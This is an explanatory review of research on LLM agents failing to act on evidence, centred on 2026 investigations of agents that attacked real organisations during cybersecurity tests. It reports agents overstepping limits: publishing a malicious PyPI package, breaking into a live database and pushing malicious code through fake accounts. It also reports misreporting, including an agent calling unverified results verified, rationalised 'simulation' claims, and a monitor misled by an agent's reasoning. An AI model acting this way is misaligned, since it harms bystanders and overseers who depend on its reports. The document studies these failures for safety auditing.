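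### The gap in larger models

Most of this evidence comes from small models and toy grids, but capable models also fail to make good use of what they know. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had four models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. The models had to infer hidden problems, such as a congested port, from unreliable signs, and explain each order in writing. Each named 84% to 88% of the problems, usually in the week they began.

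The researchers scored the resulting costs on a scale where 0 is the cost of a simple reordering rule that ignores the signs and 1 is the cost of a Bayesian planner with the same information as the models. GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.49. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored −0.13 and −0.23, so their decisions cost more than the simple rule would have, even though their diagnoses were mostly correct.

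In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified a congested port but treated the 104 units still in transit as enough and ordered nothing, although it had been out of stock for two weeks. Deb and Krishnan regard this as a failure to act on a correct belief. It could also reflect a faulty transition model, if Claude misjudged when the goods would arrive. The planner knew the true odds of each problem starting and ending, while the models had only a description in words, so some of the gap between the planner's scores and theirs may come from poorer forecasts.

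### Agents that overlook new evidence

Sometimes an agent acts consistently on a belief it should already have abandoned. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents doing household tasks in a text simulation. An agent might read that a knife was on the table, then reason that it still needed to find one.

The researchers collected 100 such cases and asked the agent a yes-no question about the overlooked fact at three points. Before its last action, the agent leaned towards neither answer. After acting, but before seeing the result, it leaned strongly towards the wrong one. Seeing the result moved it only slightly back towards the right answer. Wang and colleagues call this *belief inertia*.

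With a correct description of the situation added to its prompt, the agent answered correctly and completed many more of the tasks. In these cases the false belief seems to have caused the failure, although the description may also have helped by repeating the important fact.

The paper's remedy is to make the agent predict the result of its action, compare the prediction with what it observes, and write down an updated belief before acting again. This raised success rates by an average of 3.3 percentage points with only a prompt change for DeepSeek V3.2, and by 10.4 points after training two small Qwen models to do it. Asking DeepSeek to reflect several times instead used more tokens and worked less well. However, the paper's formula for the prediction step already includes the new observation, so the agent may not be making a true prediction.

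When an agent fails to act on evidence, an auditor needs to know whether it missed the evidence or noticed it and carried on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 68 failed runs in which the agent's record contained evidence against its mistake before the failure became apparent. In 41 of them, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, which is consistent with belief inertia. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway. In one of these, an agent assigned to check the results noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

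Ignoring information isn't always a mistake. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted solutions where agents would come across them. In over 90% of attempts at one set of tasks, agents saw documentation for a command that returned the complete solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. The researchers interpret this as a lack of curiosity, but an agent might also avoid such a command because it looks like cheating.

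### Agents that check before acting

Beliefs can also become outdated because the world changes. *Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026) presents EnvProbe, which lets an agent use a step to look up the current value of something it believes. The probe examines the environment, not the agent's activations. EnvProbe selects what to check by adding four scores: how important the fact is to the task, how closely the next action depends on it, how long ago the agent last checked it, and how unsure the agent says it is about the fact.

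They tested it with GPT-4o mini in three small simulated worlds. In tasks involving software tools, 43.1% of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end, compared with 31.3% when it checked at regular intervals. In tasks about locations and routes, the figures were 34.1% and 30.3%. In another of their comparisons, 38.7% of beliefs were correct for agents that never checked in those tasks, so checking may not have helped there.

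The agent's uncertainty poorly predicted which of its beliefs were wrong, since an agent can be confident and mistaken. Removing the uncertainty score raised the accuracy of the agent's beliefs in the tool tasks to 48.8%, but its success rate fell from 20.5% to 8.2%, probably because it spent more of its limited steps on checks.

A check is worth running only if its result could change what the agent does. For the agent deciding whether to delete a server, a perfect status check was worth up to 0.4. If deleting the server had been the better choice whether or not it was live, the same check would have been worth nothing, however unsure the agent was. None of EnvProbe's four scores estimates this value.

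## Did the agent think it was in a simulation? The 2026 investigations

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, apparently because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) corrected this account. The company now thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards concluding that the targets were simulated, and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

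As with the deleted database, the remedy depends on which account is right. Clearer labels would help if the agent sincerely believed the real companies were part of a simulation, but not if it would have attacked them anyway. In October, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic each published an investigation of a similar incident in AISI's own tests. Together, these are the fullest attempts so far to establish what capable agents believed about their environment when they caused harm.

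### The attack on PyPI

All of Anthropic's incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a mock company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, the agent had no internet access, but because of a configuration error it could access the real internet.

In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and expected a simulated user to install it. Fifteen outside computers installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One company's computer leaked login details, which the agent used to get into that company's live database. During a run of nearly 1,900 actions, the agent repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

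Anthropic investigated this belief in five ways.

### What the agent wrote

The first method was to read the agent's chain of thought. At action 81, the agent noted that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, then concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated. When security scanners installed the package, the agent took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

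In its reasoning, the agent clearly labelled new evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, in about 1% of actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of actions and didn't address the question in the other 27%. In five places, it responded to signs of reality by noting that its next step would succeed either way. None of those steps was harmful, so they don't prove that it was indifferent to harm. But the agent never systematically tested whether it was in a simulation, even though its plan had led it to search for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which an exercise is unlikely to require.

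### What it said when asked

For the second method, the researchers cut the recorded run at many points, inserted a question about whether the agent's actions might affect real systems, and sampled the model's answers. The share that acknowledged possible real-world impact changed a great deal during the run:

| Point in the run | Answers acknowledging real-world impact |
|---|---|
| Shortly after the agent decided to publish the package (about action 70) | 88% |
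| Until about action 170 | About 60% |
| Action 250 | About 15% |
| From the first summary (about action 870), including publication | Near zero |
| After the second summary (about action 1,690) | About 40%, then about 30% |

The summaries come from *compaction*, in which the model condenses a record that has grown too long to process and continues from the shorter version. Compaction adds no new evidence about the outside world, so the jump after the second summary probably reflects how the record presented the situation.

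The agent acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when it talks to people. The agent could also have inferred from the offer of privacy that something was wrong. It was slightly less likely to acknowledge harm just after a dangerous action (13%) than after other actions (17%), but that gap is too small to be strong evidence.

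When the agent admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of these cases, it changed its answer and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first gave a 5% probability that its target was real, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%, though it had learned nothing new about the target. Anthropic concludes that at least one of the contradictory answers can't have been an honest report. The contradiction could also mean that the model had no settled estimate to report.

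### The same evidence, one piece at a time

The third method tests whether the agent could have interpreted the evidence correctly. The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the agent had received, without the rest of the run, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system.

The contrast between 79% and 1% exaggerates the bias. The copies had to answer a question that the agent could ignore, and they hadn't seen the prompt that ruled out internet access. That prompt gives an agent that trusts its instructions good reason to start out thinking that anything resembling the internet is fake.

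But that can't justify the same conclusion hundreds of actions later. Suppose the agent starts out giving a one-in-a-thousand chance that the internet is real, then finds ten independent clues that are each twice as likely if it is. The clues together multiply the odds by 1,024, which raises the probability to about 51%. The agent could avoid this only by supposing that the simulation was good enough to produce every clue, in which case no clue would count against it. But hardly anyone could build such a simulation, so the agent should have thought it very unlikely from the start.

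### Rerunning the agent with edited evidence

In the fourth method, *resampling*, an auditor picks a point in the recorded run, edits what the agent has seen, and has the model continue from there many times to see whether its actions change. This method doesn't depend on the agent's account of itself.

Anthropic did this at action 58, when the agent was exploring what it could reach, and at action 67, just before it committed to publishing the package. The researchers added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate information, to some versions and signs of a fake one to others. At action 67, signs of a real system raised the share of continuations in which the agent wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the agent went ahead about 45% of the time whichever signs it saw. At action 58, it went outside its intended environment in roughly 74% to 89% of continuations,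 and the signs again had no significant effect.

The researchers then asked the agent whether its actions might affect real people or systems. Across both points, the agent said they would or might in 10% of unedited continuations, 17% of those with evidence of reality and 3% of those with evidence of a simulation. The uncertainty in these figures is large, but an agent that wrote at action 67 that its target might be real would often have denied, when asked, that anyone could be affected.

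Only an explicit statement made a clear difference. When the agent's results included the statement that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the agent never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

A reminder of the exercise's limits worked too, but its effect weakened quickly. The agent stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the record ended with a reminder that only named systems were in scope. It did so in 55% when one of its own turns followed the reminder, and in 40% when three did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this momentum and suspects that it also affected how the agent read new evidence.

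Resampling also has a weakness, because each rerun started from a record full of the agent's earlier conduct, and some of the bad behaviour may have only continued that conduct. The agent might have behaved differently in a run from the beginning with clearer evidence.

### What the activations suggested

Finally, Anthropic used two tools that translate activations into words, the natural language autoencoder (NLA) and the template lens (T-lens). In the text of 234 actions, the agent explicitly called the environment simulated. For 44 of them (19%), the NLA's description indicated that something was real, though nothing in the nearby text did. For example, the NLA described a real payment page while the agent wrote about a simulated one. In the T-lens output, words of doubt such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated,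 compared with 8.2% in matched sentences.

Anthropic rightly considers this weak evidence that the agent was less sure than it claimed. The payment page was real, so the activations would have encoded details typical of a real page whether or not the agent had drawn any conclusion from them. Anthropic gives a control for the T-lens comparison but not for the NLA. It would help to know how often the same NLA produces "real" when an agent is working in a simulation.

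The NLA also described some of the agent's answers as rationalisations. Among 2,430 answers in which the agent called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, 103 (4%) repeatedly produced NLA descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". But the agent was arguing for continuing in those answers, so the descriptions may just reflect the text.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 had gone further, reporting that the model was aware that its reckless actions were transgressive while it took them. That claim concerns whether the model represented an action as wrong, not whether it believed its surroundings were real.

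Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But relying on the chain of thought led to the mistaken claim in July. Resampling gives better evidence about which beliefs affected the agent's actions, because the researchers changed the evidence the agent saw and watched what it did.

### A model that stopped

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, seemed to take the question more seriously. Its target shut down partway through the exercise, and the model reached the real internet while looking for it. The model used roughly 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real, and decided that it was in a sealed replica. It then attacked nearby systems that it took for other competitors' targets. When it recognised the name of a real company, it declared the company out of scope and stopped.

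Resampling suggests the agent was lucky to correct its apparent false belief so quickly. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions offered a separate 5.5% chance of stopping, the agent would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But if an agent that carries on once tends to keep carrying on, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

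This agent's belief about whether the situation was real did influence its behavior. Replacing the company's name with a fictitious one reduced the rate to zero. The researchers also wrote the start of the agent's reasoning for it. The agent always backed off when they wrote that the situation was real, never when they wrote that it was simulated, and 14% of the time when they wrote a neutral opening. The agent evidently could act on the right conclusion but rarely reached it on its own.

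The comparison with evidence shown in isolation is also fairer here than for Mythos 5, because it covers a period when the agent was actively debating whether it was in a simulation. The agent labelled 31% of the evidence as real, while a fresh copy shown the evidence in isolation labelled 66% as real. When the researchers replayed the debate, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time. Unlike Mythos 5, it readily admitted bias, conceding at least some in every answer and changing its verdict to "real" in 28% of them.

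The researchers also gave the model an option that the original exercise lacked: it could give up without penalty if a fault had made its task impossible. It always took the offer within four turns of losing its target. From the point where it debated whether the internet was real, it took the offer within ten turns 40% of the time.

### An agent that knew its target was real

In a third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost identical to that of the fictional target. Asked during the attack whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time. But it wrongly said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system, and the explanation it favoured most was that the organisers had made an arrangement with a real company.

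Resampling confirmed that this was the belief that mattered. The table gives the share of reruns in which Anthropic found that the agent took some action against the company's system:

| Evidence added to the run | Agent acted against the system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23%, mostly just reading data |
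| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

An auditor who asked this agent only whether it was in a simulation would have found an accurate belief and missed its false belief that it had permission. That false belief was also shallow. When the researchers asked who had granted permission, the agent always conceded that it had none, but without being asked, the agent questioned ownership or authorisation in its reasoning in only 1.5% of reruns.

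### The UK institute's incident

In AISI's incident, by contrast, the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access. It said it had not instructed the models to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The agents therefore had less reason to assume that everything they reached was fake.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times and found 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to the software project of a developer unconnected to the exercise, then used fake accounts to press for its approval, but the developer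 rejected the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

The agent called the people it targeted "personas". In August, AISI said it did not know to what extent the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated that question for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

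### Sixteen edits and no change

They used the agent's own summary of its work, taken just before it submitted the malicious code. They first replaced misleading words, such as "personas", with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications. Some weakened the supposed link between the developer and the exercise, while others stated outright that the agent was on the live internet, that the developer was out of scope, or that the attack would affect real people.

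Starting from each edited summary, the researchers asked the model direct questions about the developer and, separately, let it resume the task for up to 50 turns in a simulator with no internet connection. They ran the simulation 25 times at each of nine edit counts, from 0 to 16.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section whose heading was an instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 samples.

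The experiment may understate how much the agent's beliefs mattered. The edited summary still contained a ranked list of next steps for the attack, so the agent read its own plan alongside reasons to drop it. Järviniemi and colleagues also counted preparing for an attack as continuing it. They point out that limits on a task would normally appear in the instructions, not in a summary. But most overseers would expect an agent to stop if it can say that the attack will harm someone.

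The agent could not determine the truth by investigating either. When the researchers told Mythos 5 to look into whether the developer was real and report back, it concluded every time that the developer was simulated. The other models mostly concluded that the developer was real.

### Other models, and why GPT-6 Astra was left out

Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same comparison on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also attacked frequently in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. Opus 5.5 was the only model that never attacked.

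The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether the developer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. If an auditor had asked only one of these questions, their verdict on the other three models could have depended on which one they chose.

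The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis because it was too aware of being in a simulation. In 89% of runs in a separate, larger evaluation, it correctly stated that the results of its commands, which a simulator generated, were fabricated. If an agent has correctly concluded that nothing it touches is real, its attacks are weak evidence of what it would do to a real person. The experiment's edits were meant to vary the agent's belief, but they were not a reliable way to do that with GPT-6 Astra.

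### A sincere mistake?

The July explanation was that the agents sincerely but wrongly believed they were in a simulation. Their training makes this plausible. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may lean towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest conduct by saying, correctly, that its environment was simulated.

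If the belief that it was in a simulation governed the agent's actions, evidence against that belief should have made it attack less. Explicit statements had this effect on Mythos 5 in the PyPI incident and on the internal research model. Weaker evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did. The belief could still have been sincere if this evidence only lowered the agent's confidence from near certainty to, say, 80%. Even then, attacking despite a 20% chance of harming strangers would be reckless, and a false belief would excuse little of that. AISI's results are harder still to reconcile with a sincere mistake, because the agent kept attacking when it answered that a real person would be harmed.

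### Motivated reasoning

Both organisations favour a second explanation, *motivated reasoning*, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. The agent reaches a conclusion partly because the conclusion would allow it to continue, and not because the evidence supports it. If this is right, the agent's errors will mostly point the same way, and they may grow as it becomes more committed to its plan.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the developer was real. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the developer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. In 34% of answers, the agent argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the developer was part of the exercise. In 12%, it treated clocks showing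 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although 2026 was the correct year.

Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the idea that the developer was simulated. That fits motivated reasoning, but a person defending a sincere belief also tends to give only reasons that support it. The researchers' stronger evidence comes from runs with all 16 edits, where Mythos 5 called the developer simulated more often as its attack went on. Another model reviewed what the agent had learned in those runs and judged that, in 18 of 25 runs, the new evidence pointed away from any link between the developer and the exercise. It pointed towards a link in only one.

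Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain the errors. The cause may be more mechanical. Language models tend to continue text in keeping with what came before, so after a record has repeatedly called everything simulated, another such sentence is more likely. The jump in acknowledged harm after a compaction suggests that this contributed. To distinguish this effect from motivation, investigators could show the agent identical evidence with and without a permitted way to give up. If it read the evidence better when it no longer needed the attack, that would be a sign of motivation. Anthropic measured whether the internal model gave up, but did not report whether offering that option changed how it read the evidence.

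### No single belief

A third possibility is that Mythos 5 had no single belief about its situation. The model might represent its situation one way when answering a question and another way in the middle of a long task. If so, its answers should depend on the form of the question as much as on the evidence, and should predict its actions poorly.

Much of the evidence fits this. The promise of privacy doubled the rate at which the agent acknowledged harm. Four edits reversed its answers, while 16 left its actions unchanged. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may have generalised well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks, though they lacked the information about training needed to test this.

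The same results could come from an agent that has one belief but ignores it when acting, as in the belief-action gap. Text alone may not distinguish these two explanations. A causal intervention on activations that encode whether the environment is real might distinguish them, by showing whether the agent's answers and actions both change accordingly. None of the five methods in Anthropic's September assessment included this test.

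The results for Mythos 5 are enough to reject a sincere mistake as the full explanation. They best fit an agent whose reasoning was biased towards continuing and whose answers and actions depended on different parts of its context. A single probability that the environment was real would describe such an agent poorly.

### A monitor that accepted the excuse

The false belief also affected oversight. Anthropic uses a language model to read its agents' records after the fact and flag sabotage or recklessness. When Anthropic tested this monitor on the PyPI run, it flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions. The monitor had concluded from the agent's reasoning that the environment was simulated and so nobody could be harmed. With the chain of thought removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

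Hiding the agent's reasoning from monitors isn't a general solution. In the internal research model's run, the monitor flagged the attack only because the agent had noticed the harm and written about it. It flagged nothing when given only the actions and results. An overseer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raised an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms. Anthropic's separate monitors that block agents from leaving their test environments reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents, and they work without determining what the agent believed.

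### What outside investigators could use

Järviniemi and colleagues had the models' full chains of thought, but they analysed only reasoning text, answers and behaviour. They acknowledge that the reasoning text and answers come from the models under investigation and are hard to verify. Only Anthropic's assessment also used readings of activations, and those were its weakest evidence.

Both organisations have asked METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, to review their findings. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide-ranging access for its own four incidents, including access to transcripts from outside the period in question and to staff who are allowed to share confidential information. METR had already worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and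 data. That investigation covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

### Better behaviour or better detection of tests?

Newer models did much less harm in AISI's larger evaluation, which placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues recorded how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it didn't:

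| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
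| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's perfect score is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model held back mainly by obstacles may attack once it can overcome them. But the newer Claude models may have behaved well because they suspected that someone was checking. Their reasoning raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5's did, which was in only 2% of runs.

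The two organisations disagree about this, as XenoSpectrum notes. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI says it can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test. Anthropic has some direct evidence for its view. Before releasing Mythos 5, it had removed some training environments that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It later trained another version from the same midpoint with a wider range of such environments. That version's average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model, though these scores also came from simulated tests.

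Tests can overstate the harm a model would do if the model thinks its actions have no real effects, and understate that harm if the model thinks examiners are judging it. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only after saying that the environment was simulated.

AISI advises evaluators not to dismiss a run as harmless play because the agent said it was in a simulation, since agents also say this when it is false. OpenAI has reported signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real.
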